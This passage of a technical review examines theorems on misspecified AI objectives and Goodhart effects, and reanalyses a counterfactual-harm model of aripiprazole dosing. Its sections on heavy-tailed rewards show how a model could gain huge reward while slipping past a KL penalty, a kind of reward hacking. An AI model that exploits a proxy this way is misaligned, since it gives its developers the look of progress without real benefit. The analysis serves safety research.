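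The paper's third result is closer to the depot example. Here the system's objective includes every attribute that people care about, and more of each is always better, but the system may trade them off at the wrong rates. It can bring true utility down to a given level if and only if some state on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling, is that bad. In the paper's example, a restaurant's AI system has an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the exchange rate is wrong enough, the system serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody. This is the general form of the problem described earlier, in which a harm is counted but given too little weight. The system does serve extra meals in return, but the theorem sets no upper or lower limit on how many. The system can reach the worst possible state, rather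 than just a bad one, only if the set of possible states has an odd shape that Cross and colleagues call "not terribly natural".

All three results show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned, and describe their own spiked function as not particularly natural. Estimating the probability would require knowing how training selects among the functions that pass the test. Trained models seem to favour simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so this tendency doesn't settle how likely a catastrophic proxy is.

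Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to a claim about likelihood. They first compare two robots that are ignorant in different ways. An untrained humanoid robot that moves at random falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a meaningless reward might rearrange the whole world to do so. The paper sets a safety threshold between these two levels of performance and calls anything below it catastrophic. The word is weaker here than in the railway example, because an outcome can count as catastrophic even though far worse ones may be possible.

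They then prove that a maximiser can stay above the threshold on average only if its proxy contains enough information about true reward. The minimum is

(1 / *p*) × *D*

where *p* is the chance that a capable system could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taken for the most attainable outcome. *D* grows as good outcomes become rarer. The information has to cover many outcomes because the system may find that the first good one on its list is impossible, and the second, and so on. Because the result is about averages, a proxy that falls short of the minimum does fail on average.

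How worrying this is depends on how much information the designer must supply. For an AI system that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues guess that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes, which is more than any designer could supply. But suppose that true reward runs from −1 to 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, a meaningless reward leads to a true reward of about 0.01, and *p* is one in a million. The formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Training data often contains far more than that, although having enough information does not guarantee safety.

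The basic theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so a system that learns one train crash is bad learns nothing about any other crash. A second version lets the system generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little, because outcomes in the same group usually could not happen together. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

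### Heavy-tailed errors

Another group of theorems models the proxy as true utility plus an error, and describes what happens when a system selects actions with extremely high proxy scores. Some of those actions are very good and others have very large errors. Which kind is more common depends on how quickly extreme values of utility and error become rare. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls, as with financial returns, and *light-tailed* if they become rare faster, as in the normal distribution.

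Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy *U* as *V* + *X*, where *V* is true utility and *X* is the error. Suppose that *V* and *X* are independent and that a system picks at random among actions whose proxy score is above some cutoff. If errors are light-tailed and true utility has no upper limit, raising the cutoff raises average true utility without limit. If errors are heavy-tailed and true utility is sufficiently lighter-tailed, average true utility falls back towards its level without selection as the cutoff rises, because a very high score then almost always comes from a very large error.

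The paper is mainly about a safeguard used in training language models. Developers often train a model to maximise a reward learned from people's judgements, and add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is large when the new model often does things that the old one would almost never have done. The penalty can fail when the reward has heavy tails. Suppose that the original model's chance of getting a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³. A new model that gets a reward above 1,000 one time in a hundred has raised its average reward by more than 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead gets a reward above a million one time in 100,000, the average still rises by more than 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. With ever larger and rarer rewards, a model can get as high an average reward as you like while remaining almost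 identical to the original, and so almost no more useful.

In this paper, "catastrophic" means that true utility ends no higher than it began. Such an outcome wastes effort but doesn't have to involve any harm.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open-source reward models and found that their rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score very highly. Using their highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have raised average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. Their theorem for light tails predicts good results only when errors are independent of true utility, so they suspect that a dependence between the two explains why other researchers have seen true utility fall during training against reward models.

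#### When an omitted harm is an error of this kind

Suppose that the proxy *U* is benefit and that true utility *V* is benefit minus harm. Then *X* = *U* − *V* is the harm. Harm is heavy-tailed when rare disasters dominate, but the theorems require more than heavy-tailed harm to imply that a benefit proxy is dangerous.

The first problem is the assumption that harm is independent of true utility. Under this assumption, an action with one more unit of harm must have, on average, one more unit of benefit, since otherwise its true utility would be lower. This is the opposite of a large harm for a small benefit, and because the extra benefit offsets the extra harm, true utility returns to its starting level instead of falling far below it. The second problem is that the result on KL divergence requires the proxy, here the benefit, to be heavy-tailed. A benefit that levels off has a maximum, so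 it has no heavy tail, however great the harm. The drug curves of the previous section therefore fall outside these theorems.

Other work drops the independence assumption. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) constructs a case in which average true utility falls without limit as the proxy rises. The proxy's error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of true utility, so the proxy looks accurate everywhere. But the error's tail is heaviest where true utility is worst, so the very highest scores come mostly from terrible actions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses a case in which large errors tend to come with low true utility, and selection drives true utility to its minimum. Lighter tails make it fall faster in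 that case, so heavy tails are not a reliable measure of danger without independence.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also study the case where true utility and error both follow normal distributions and may be correlated. True utility still rises with the proxy as long as true utility varies more than the error. When the proxy measures benefit but omits harm, and the two are jointly normal, their formula implies that selecting for benefit raises true utility if each extra unit of benefit brings less than one unit of harm on average, and lowers it if each brings more. The average harm from an extra unit of benefit is the same at every level of benefit.

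El-Mhamdi and Hoang discuss the case closest to an omitted harm with a capped benefit, but they prove nothing about it. In this case, the proxy has no long upper tail but true utility has a long lower one, so large errors and terrible outcomes are essentially the same events. How much damage optimisation does would then depend mostly on true utility. They call this discussion "somewhat speculative" because the error is no longer independent and their main theorems don't apply.

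The paper does give a simulation in which a small gain in the proxy comes with a huge loss of true utility. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the proxy and true utility had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest true utility scored 56,539 on that measure. The setting with the highest proxy score got 61,099 on the proxy and only 986 on true utility. The paper lists the first setting's proxy score as 56,539 too, which may be a misprint. If it is correct, switching from the first setting to the second raised the proxy by 8% and cut true utility by 98%. The 8% was not a benefit to anyone, because the proxy and true utility both estimate the same user's satisfaction and the proxy's estimate was wrong.

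### Ways to limit optimisation

Several of these papers propose remedies, and each remedy requires the designers to know something.

The simplest remedy is to hold every unmentioned attribute fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in a suitable proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. But the designers left those attributes out because they could not list or measure them all, and a robot can't easily avoid affecting something that nobody has described to it.

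Designers could also keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call an attribute sensitive if a unit of resources spent on it adds a lot to true utility. At regular intervals, a person gives the robot a new proxy made of the attributes that are currently most sensitive. As long as the robot is efficient and moves slowly enough between updates, true utility rises until the top attributes are equally sensitive. If the proxy instead contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all others fixed, the process converges on the best possible state. Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute at some point and know how much each contributes to true utility, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

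He prefers a less demanding version, which he calls "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, run the system until things start to get worse, stop it, then look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, though even that can be hard to tell because harm may appear years later or have some other cause. People must also be able to switch the system off.

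If people can't observe true utility at all, they have to decide in advance when to stop optimising a proxy for it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for errors that follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. When a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with true utility, selecting anything narrower than about the top half of actions may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits depend on the shape of the error, and much harder selection is safe when errors are normally distributed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approaches the same problem by examining how much reward gain a given number of human comparisons can support, whatever method turns them into a reward.

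Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimisation of a proxy can be worthwhile even when full optimisation is catastrophic. Their result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is that for any limit on how much information a proxy may contain, however tight, some proxy within that limit improves on the starting policy when optimised by the right amount. The law requires only that some of the equally promising starting policies turn out better than others. It doesn't specify which proxy to use or how much to optimise it, and the gain may be very small.

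Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, a design that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction instead of taking the best one. Suppose it uses the top 1% of a pool in which one action in 10,000 is disastrous. Even if all the disastrous actions are in that top 1%, it picks one of them only 1% of the time, whereas a maximiser might do so every time. The method works only if the pool is mostly safe. When harm rises steadily with benefit, as with many drugs, the top 1% consists of the highest doses in the pool, and a random choice among them is safe only if those doses are safe.

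## A dose-response model of the drug aripiprazole

The theorems do not establish how much benefit a system gains in exchange for the harm it does. Richens and colleagues used a curve fitted to trials of the antipsychotic aripiprazole to calculate how both benefit and harm change with the dose. Their results depend on a particular definition of harm, which compares a person's outcome with what would have happened to the same person otherwise.

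### Counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues motivate the definition with the two treatments described earlier, which both leave 80% of patients alive. In the model behind the example, three independent traits determine what happens to a patient. Half of all patients are robust and recover without treatment. Two fifths are resistant to Treatment 1, which does nothing for them, and one fifth are allergic to Treatment 2, which kills them. For every 100 patients, the results are:

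| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Same outcome either way | 70 | 50 |
| Total who recover | 80 | 80 |

The 10 patients whom Treatment 2 kills are a fifth of the 50 who would have recovered untreated.

*Counterfactual harm* is how much worse off someone is than they would have been under a default action, and it is zero if they are better off. Benefit is the reverse. If *U* is a person's utility, then

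harm = max(0, *U*<sub>default</sub> − *U*<sub>action</sub>)

benefit = max(0, *U*<sub>action</sub> − *U*<sub>default</sub>)

This follows what Richens and colleagues describe as the most widely accepted account of harm in philosophy, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Anyone assessing harm this way has to choose a default for comparison, which would usually be a placebo for a medicine and standard care for a negligent doctor. The definition has critics, including Sawant and Stensrud (2025), who show in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* that it can rank three treatments in a circle.

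For any one person, either harm or benefit is zero, so benefit minus harm always equals *U*<sub>action</sub> − *U*<sub>default</sub>. Averaging over everyone gives an identity:

expected utility gained = expected benefit − expected harm

Expected utility is 30 − 0 = 30 for Treatment 1 and 40 − 10 = 30 for Treatment 2, so a system that maximises it could choose either.

To make a system prefer Treatment 1, Richens and colleagues replace utility with a harm-penalised objective,

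*U* − λ*h*

where *h* is counterfactual harm and λ is harm aversion, which makes the total weight on harm 1 + λ. Any λ above zero favours Treatment 1. Ordinary expected utility is a *factual objective*, one that depends only on the action, its context and the outcome, so a system can estimate it from outcome data. The penalty also requires a causal model of what would have happened under the default.

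Another of their examples shows how large λ may have to be. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. With λ at zero, the assistant multiplies by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. Compared with leaving the investment alone, the expected harm is about $158, the highest of any option. But the average return rises by $1,900, about 12 times as much, so the assistant switches to the safe $10 only when λ exceeds about 12.

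### Five trials and one curve

The drug model uses a dose-response curve that Crippa and Orsini estimated from five randomised trials, mainly to demonstrate a statistical method for combining trials that tested different doses. The trials divided 1,581 patients into 18 groups, five of which received a placebo. Crippa and Orsini describe the patients as schizoaffective, but Crippa's description of the same dataset, *Five clinical trials on the relation between aripiprazole and schizophrenia*, gives the illness as schizophrenia.

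All five trials measured symptoms on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), which has 30 items, each rated from 1 to 7. A lower total means milder symptoms. The outcome is how many points a patient's total fell during treatment. Teams led by Cutler, McEvoy, Kane and Potkin ran four of the trials, and the data for the fifth, Study 94202, come from a paper on publication bias.

| Trial | Patients | Average improvement beyond placebo, in PANSS points |
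|---|---|---|
| Cutler, 2006 | 360 | 2.9 at 2 mg, 5.3 at 5 mg, 6.0 at 10 mg |
| McEvoy, 2007 | 410 | 12.7 at 10 mg, 9.4 at 15 mg, 12.1 at 20 mg |
| Kane, 2002 | 301 | 12.6 at 15 mg, 8.5 at 30 mg |
| Potkin, 2003 | 297 | 9.5 at 20 mg, 8.9 at 30 mg |
| Study 94202 | 213 | 9.6 at 2 mg, 10.1 at 10 mg, 14.4 at 30 mg |

Crippa and Orsini fitted a spline to each trial, which is a curve made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly at points called knots. They put the knots at 0, 10 and 30 mg a day and then averaged the five curves, giving more weight to the more precise ones. For a daily dose *d* between 10 and 30 mg, the pooled curve is

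improvement = 0.937*d* − 1.156*s*

*s* = (*d*³ − 1.5(*d* − 10)³) / 900

The first coefficient sets how steeply the curve starts, and the second sets how strongly it bends. At 19.3 mg, the straight part contributes 18.1 points and the bend subtracts 7.7, leaving a peak improvement of 10.4 points. By 30 mg, the improvement falls to 8.8 points.

The data do not establish that doses above 20 mg are less effective than 20 mg. Crippa and Orsini fitted straight lines on either side of 20 mg. Above that dose, improvement fell by 0.28 points per extra milligram, but the decline was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18). They also tried an Emax curve, which never falls, but it fitted the low doses poorly.

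### Benefit and harm at each dose

To get harm from this curve, Richens and colleagues need to know how much the drug's effect varies as well as its average. They treat both coefficients as random, with variances of 0.03 and 0.10, and assume for simplicity that they are independent. The effect at a given dose then follows a normal distribution around the curve, with standard deviation

σ = √(0.03*d*² + 0.10*s*²)

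Harm occurs when the effect falls below zero, meaning that a patient's symptoms improve less than they would have on placebo. If Δ is the average improvement over placebo, the expected harm is

σφ(Δ/σ) − ΔΦ(−Δ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(−Δ/σ) is the chance of an effect below zero. These formulas give the following values.

| Dose (mg a day) | Average improvement over placebo | Expected harm | Chance of doing worse than on placebo |
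|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.09 | less than 0.000001 | 0.0002% |
| 16.3 | 10.19 | 0.0005 | 0.06% |
| 17.3 | 10.31 | 0.0012 | 0.12% |
| 18.3 | 10.38 | 0.0026 | 0.24% |
| 19.3 | 10.40 | 0.0052 | 0.42% |
| 30 | 8.84 | 0.42 | 12% |

The results match those that Richens and colleagues report. The best dose is 19.3 mg when λ is zero and 17.3 mg when λ is 100. Compared with 19.3 mg, a dose of about 18.3 mg halves the harm and reduces the benefit by 0.2%, while a dose of about 16.3 mg avoids 90% of the harm and reduces the benefit by 2%.

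Harm falls so steeply as the dose is lowered because it comes from the far tail of a normal distribution. Near the peak, average improvement hardly changes with the dose, but the standard deviation σ keeps growing as the dose rises. Zero effect is 3.2 standard deviations below the average at 16.3 mg and 2.6 below it at 19.3 mg, which makes an effect below zero about seven times as likely at the higher dose.

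The smallest possible change in a PANSS total is one point, when one item moves by one step. The expected harm at the peak dose is about a two-hundredth of that, and the expected benefit is 2,000 times the harm. Richens and colleagues argue that a large λ is appropriate because medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm, but here the ratio is already very high with no extra weight on harm.

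In this model, the "extreme harm values" that they warn of are extreme only as a multiple of the harm at slightly lower doses. The same formula gives 80 times as much harm at 30 mg, the highest dose in the trials, as at the chosen dose. Raising the dose from 16.3 to 19.3 mg adds 0.21 points of improvement and less than 0.005 points of harm, so someone would need a λ above about 44 to prefer the lower dose.

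The benefit half of the claim, that the last 3 mg above 16.3 mg (nearly a fifth more drug) add only 2% to the improvement, is better supported because it depends only on the average curve and not on any calculation of harm. It is still less certain than it looks, because none of the trials tested a dose between 15 and 20 mg, and the spline interpolates the effect of every dose in this comparison. Crippa and Orsini estimated that 10.4 mg gives 80% of the maximum improvement, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.0 to 16.7 mg. The data are therefore compatible with a loss of about 20% of the benefit at 16.3 mg, instead of 2%.

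#### A missing harm term would hardly change the dose

The objective in this model is average improvement over placebo, which equals expected benefit minus expected harm even when λ is zero, so it is not a benefit proxy. A true benefit proxy would count every improvement over placebo and treat every patient who did worse as a zero. It would therefore measure expected benefit alone, which is average improvement plus expected harm. By the same formulas, the dose that maximises it would be about 19.4 mg instead of 19.3 mg, and expected harm would rise from 0.0052 to 0.0056 points. The dose would barely change because the improvement curve soon turns down, and the expected harm added to it is too small to make up for the lost improvement.

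The model does not include side effects. If a patient's symptoms improve by 15 points but the drug makes them too restless to sit still, the restlessness counts against the drug only if it raises the PANSS score. Crippa and Orsini mention that side effects often occur at high doses, and give this as a reason to look for a dose that is almost as effective as the best one. A system that maximised PANSS improvement would not account for that kind of harm, and the model does not estimate how much of it there is.

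### What the two variances measure

The harm figures depend on σ, so it matters whether the variances of 0.03 and 0.10 describe differences between patients, differences between trials, or uncertainty about the average curve.

In Crippa and Orsini's paper, the variances come from the estimated covariance matrix of the pooled coefficients, so they measure uncertainty about the average curve across five trials. More trials would normally shrink them, even if patients' responses varied as much as before. A separate quantity in the meta-analysis describes how much the true curve varies between trials, and a test found no substantial evidence of such variation (*p* = 0.90). Richens and colleagues use the variances as though each patient's own curve were drawn from a distribution with those variances. Their 0.42% is therefore closer to the probability that 19.3 mg of aripiprazole is worse than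 placebo on average than to the share of patients whom the drug makes worse.

Even as a measure of that uncertainty, the figure is far too high, because the two coefficients are not independent. Crippa and Orsini give their covariance as −0.05, which is a correlation of about −0.9. If the true curve starts more steeply than the estimate, it almost certainly bends more strongly too, since otherwise it would miss the data at the middle doses. The two errors largely cancel, and the correct formula has a third term for this:

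σ = √(0.03*d*² + 0.10*s*² − 0.10*ds*)

At 19.3 mg, the first two terms add up to 15.6 and the third subtracts 12.8, which lowers the standard deviation from 3.9 points to about 1.7. Crippa and Orsini's confidence interval at the peak, from 7.48 to 13.30 points, implies a standard error of about 1.5. The difference probably comes from rounding in the published coefficients.

With this correction, an effect of zero is more than six standard deviations below the average instead of 2.6, and expected harm at the peak falls from about 0.005 points to less than a billionth of a point. Multiplying a harm this small by a λ of 100 has no visible effect on the best dose.

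Including the covariance also reverses the comparison between doses. Expected harm becomes slightly higher at 17.3 mg than at 19.3 mg, and higher still at 16.3 mg. The published confidence intervals are consistent with this. The lower limit for improvement over placebo is 6.97 points at 15 mg and 7.49 points at 20 mg, so the evidence that the drug beats placebo is a little stronger at the higher dose. The reported 90% reduction in harm for a 2% loss of benefit therefore results from assuming independence.

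### How much harm could differences between patients add?

The corrected figure does not show that aripiprazole makes almost nobody's symptoms worse. Within each trial group, the standard deviation of the change in PANSS score was between 18 and 29 points, far more than the drug's average effect. The model of Richens and colleagues includes a term for this variation, but it gives each patient the same value on the drug as on placebo, so the term cancels when they compare the two outcomes and adds nothing to harm.

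Trials cannot check this assumption, because no patient takes both the drug and the placebo over the same weeks. Researchers see how outcomes vary within each group, but not how each patient would have done in the other group. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that such data can only put bounds on the share of people whom a treatment makes worse off. The bounds get tighter as researchers learn more about how patients differ.

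The trial led by Potkin shows how wide the range can be. Patients improved by an average of 5.0 points on placebo (standard deviation 21.1) and 14.5 points on 20 mg of aripiprazole (standard deviation 20.2). If both distributions are normal, the results are compatible with all of the following cases.

| Relation between a patient's outcomes on drug and placebo | Patients worse off on the drug | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm |
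|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect positive correlation | almost none | 9.5 | almost 0 | 9.5 |
| No correlation | 37% | 17.0 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Perfect negative correlation | 41% | 21.7 | 12.2 | 9.5 |

The last column is the same in every row, as the harm-benefit identity requires, and is the only one of the four numerical columns that the trial can measure. Richens and colleagues' model resembles the first row, but in an appendix they describe the second row's assumption, that the two outcomes are independent, as standard in clinical trials. Under that assumption, expected harm at 20 mg would be more than a thousand times what their model gives for 19.3 mg.

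The perfect correlations are extreme cases, and neither is likely to hold exactly. There is some evidence against the idea that patients differ only in ways that cancel. *Understanding variability*, an article on combining measures of variation across trials, describes McCutcheon and colleagues' analysis of 17,202 people in antipsychotic trials. An earlier version of the analysis found that responses varied less on antipsychotics than on placebo, but it relied on the invalid assumption that drug and placebo effects are positively correlated. The corrected analysis found more variation on the drugs and a negative correlation between the two effects. Patients who would have improved most on placebo tended to gain least from the drug, which makes it more plausible that some of them did worse on it.

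A lower dose would not necessarily be safer, even if overall harm were greater. Suppose that outcomes on drug and placebo are uncorrelated and vary equally at every dose. Each extra point of average improvement then lowers expected harm by the share of patients who are worse off on the drug, or about 0.37 points in the Potkin trial. Raising the dose from 16.3 to 19.3 mg would add 0.21 points of improvement and reduce harm by about 0.08 points. The dose with the most benefit would also have the least harm, so no value of λ would change the choice of dose.

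Harm can rise with the dose near the peak only if the drug's effect varies more from patient to patient at higher doses. There is little sign of this in the trials. In Cutler's trial, the standard deviation of outcomes was 18.3 points in each of the four groups, from placebo to 10 mg. In Kane's, it was 24.3 on placebo, 26.5 at 15 mg and 22.9 at 30 mg. However, the drug's effect on individuals could vary more at higher doses without changing these figures, if the patients who gained most were those who would have done worst on placebo.

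## The dispute over counterfactual harm

How much harm aripiprazole does depends on how each patient would have done on placebo, which no trial can measure. Richens and colleagues use this gap in the evidence to argue that a large class of objectives can lead to needless harm. Several statisticians conclude from it instead that nobody should base treatment decisions on counterfactual harm. If they are right, a system that maximises expected utility already gives harm its proper weight, and λ should be zero.

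### Theorems about factual objectives

Richens and colleagues call an action *strictly harmful* if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if a system that maximises it could choose such an action. Their harm-penalised objective, *U* − λ*h*, is never strictly harmful when λ is above zero, because that other action would always score higher.

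Two further theorems concern factual objectives, which ignore what would otherwise have happened. Under the first, maximising a person's own expected utility becomes strictly harmful after some change in how actions lead to outcomes. The second extends this to every factual objective, including a reward learned from human feedback, and holds even if developers retrain the system after the change. Both assume that the outcome matters as well as the action, so that the best result of each relevant action is better than the worst result of the others.

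The proof relies on pairs of environments that look the same in any trial. Suppose that half of all patients recover without treatment, half recover on drug A and half on drug B, and that everyone else dies. Whether a patient recovers on drug B is independent of whether they would have recovered untreated, so of every 100 patients, it kills 25 who would have lived and saves 25 who would have died. Drug A might do nothing (World 1), or it might save everyone who would have died and kill everyone who would have lived (World 2).

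| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate untreated, on A and on B | 50% each | 50% each |
| Patients harmed by A | 0% | 50% |
| Patients harmed by B | 25% | 25% |
| Less harmful drug | A | B |

A factual objective scores each drug by its outcomes, which are the same in both worlds, so it has to rank the drugs the same way in both. The objective is strictly harmful in World 2 if it ranks A first, and in World 1 if it ranks B first. If it ranks them equally, a system using it could choose the wrong drug in either world.

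The general theorem applies only when the system cannot simply fall back on the default action. The theorem's statement does not make this assumption clear, though the proof does restrict the system's options. Without the restriction, there is a counterexample. An objective that awards a point for leaving patients untreated, which is the default action, and nothing for any other action is also factual. A system that maximised it would never be strictly harmful, since the default action does no harm by definition.

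The result is also narrow for a system that maximises expected utility. Such a system always chooses an action with the highest expected utility, so it can be strictly harmful only when two actions have exactly the same expected utility. If drug A cured 51% of patients in World 2, choosing it would no longer count as strictly harmful, although it would still kill nearly half of them. The theorems don't establish how likely the bad environments are, or how much harm a system would do in them.

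The harm-penalised objective avoids the problem only if the system can identify which world it is in. Richens and colleagues assume it has a causal model with this information. When it doesn't, they suggest replacing *h* with the largest harm consistent with the data. Here that figure is 50% for both drugs in both worlds, so the cautious version does not distinguish the drugs either.

### Why penalising risk is not the same

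Designers might hope to avoid harm by penalising risk, which they can measure without counterfactuals. Richens and colleagues test this idea on the earlier example, in which Alice's AI assistant can multiply her investment, add a guaranteed $10 to it or cancel it. A risk-averse assistant maximises the average return minus β times the variance.

| β | Best multiple, and its score | Score for the free $10 | Score for cancelling | Choice |
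|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 times: 2,000 | 110 | 80 | Multiply by 20 |
| 0.002 | 2.5 times: 125 | 90 | 80 | Multiply by 2.5 |
| 0.003 | 1.67 times: 83.3 | 80 | 80 | Multiply by 1.67 |
| 0.004 | 1.25 times: 62.5 | 70 | 80 | Cancel |

No value of β makes the assistant take the free $10. The extra money doesn't change the variance of Alice's own investment, but the objective penalises the trade for that variance as though the assistant had caused it. Cancelling removes the variance but costs Alice $20 on average. Its expected harm is about $51, because the investment would often have returned more than $80.

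A harm-averse assistant takes the $10 only once λ passes about 12, because each extra multiple adds about $108 of expected benefit and only $8 of expected harm. The return-maximiser therefore does as much harm as the situation allows, but it also produces a great deal of benefit. The twentieth multiple adds as much expected benefit as the second, so even the last gains are not small.

In their other test, Richens and colleagues change the aripiprazole model. In the original, outcomes vary more at higher doses, so penalising variance leads to lower doses and less harm. The changed model adds a source of variation whose standard deviation is 10 points in untreated patients and falls to zero at 20 mg. They report that any risk-averse system now chooses a dose with less benefit and more harm than the dose that maximises expected utility.

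The part about benefit is correct, but the part about harm depends on whether the old and new variation come from the same trait in each patient. With β at about 0.2, a risk-averse system would choose roughly 17.3 mg, compared with 19.3 mg for a system that maximises expected utility.

| Source of the variation | Expected harm at 17.3 mg | Expected harm at 19.3 mg |
|---|---|---|
| One trait | 0.14 points | 0.10 points |
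| Two separate traits | 0.63 points | 0.87 points |

The first row, which uses the formula that Richens and colleagues derive for a single source of variation, supports their claim. In the second row, the risk-averse choice is the safer one. Outcomes at each dose have the same distribution in both rows, so a trial could not show which row is right. This is the same problem as in World 1 and World 2, and it undermines the example that Richens and colleagues use to illustrate their theorem.

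### A rival definition of harm

Some critics agree that harm depends on what would have happened otherwise, but think that Richens and colleagues make the wrong comparison. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) replace the default action with a *default utility*, a level of well-being that is reasonable to expect in the circumstances. On their definition, an action harms someone if the outcome is worse than the default utility and taking the action rather than some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one. They call the harm strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something even worse.

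Beckers and colleagues use a test for causation that holds some facts fixed while others change. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so simply comparing what happened with what would have happened without the heart attack implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him. He would then have lived without the heart attack, so it did harm him. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by leaving certain causal paths out of the comparison, but Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller choose the paths that give the desired answer.

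*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) measures the size of a harm by taking the default utility or the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower, and subtracting the utility of what actually happened. If there are several alternatives, the largest figure counts. The paper applies this to the two treatments that each leave 80% of patients alive, using the utility of being cured as the default. Treatment 2 would have saved 16 of the 20 patients in every 100 who die on Treatment 1, so Treatment 1 harms 16%. The same method gives 46% for treating nobody.

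| Option | Patients who survive | Harmed, compared with no treatment | Harmed, on the rival definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues consider the zero in the first row a serious fault, because it implies that doctors should prefer treating nobody to giving Treatment 2. That would follow if doctors only minimised harm. But Treatment 2 saves 30 more patients in every 100 than no treatment and harms 10, so under *U* − λ*h*, treating nobody scores higher only if λ is above 3.

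They also object that a default action can never count as harmful. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines in prescribing a drug, and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction to it. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor's action does not count as harmful. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline, and that someone who wants to know whether the drug harmed the patient should compare it with no treatment.

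Their reply also includes counterexamples to the rival definition. In one, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't, so he dies either way. The rival definition can hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not shoot, and it then implies that the officer harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues think he did not. They also think Treatment 1 does not harm people who would have died untreated, but only fails to benefit them.

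Calculating harm under the rival definition is also intractable in general, as Beckers and colleagues prove, but they expect most practical cases to involve few enough variables for the calculation to be feasible. Richens and colleagues object that even their own dose model does not fit this expectation, because its range of doses is continuous.

On either definition, minimising harm alone can be as lopsided as maximising benefit alone. *Quantifying Harm* compares a medicine that keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5) with surgery that either cures the patient fully (utility 1) or kills them (utility 0). If the patient is used to life on the medicine, 0.5 is a reasonable default utility. The medicine then does no harm, so a system that minimises expected harm will choose it however small the surgery's risk of death. If that risk is 0.1%, the system gives up 0.499 of expected utility to avoid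 0.0005 of expected harm. Beckers and colleagues present this preference as a strength of their approach because it avoids risking a bad outcome when a good enough one is certain, but this argument is more convincing when the risk of death is 10% than when it is 0.1%.

### Three tuberculosis treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud raise a different problem, which appears only with three or more options. Their hypothetical patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill. The patients can go untreated, take strong antibiotics that cause side effects, or take weak ones that do not. The possible outcomes have utilities from 1 to 6.

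| Outcome (utility) | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death (1) | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics (2) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics (3) | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Latent tuberculosis (4) | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cure with side effects (5) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cure without side effects (6) | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Expected utility | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

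Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics leave between a half and two thirds of patients better off and the rest worse off. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics leave between two thirds and five sixths of patients worse off. A doctor who switched whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment.

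Unlike the objective of Richens and colleagues, this rule changes the default at every step and counts how many people are harmed but not how badly. A patient who dies instead of surviving with a resistant infection counts the same as one who is cured with side effects instead of without them. Sawant and Stensrud themselves say that the cycle arises partly because the rule ignores the size of each harm.

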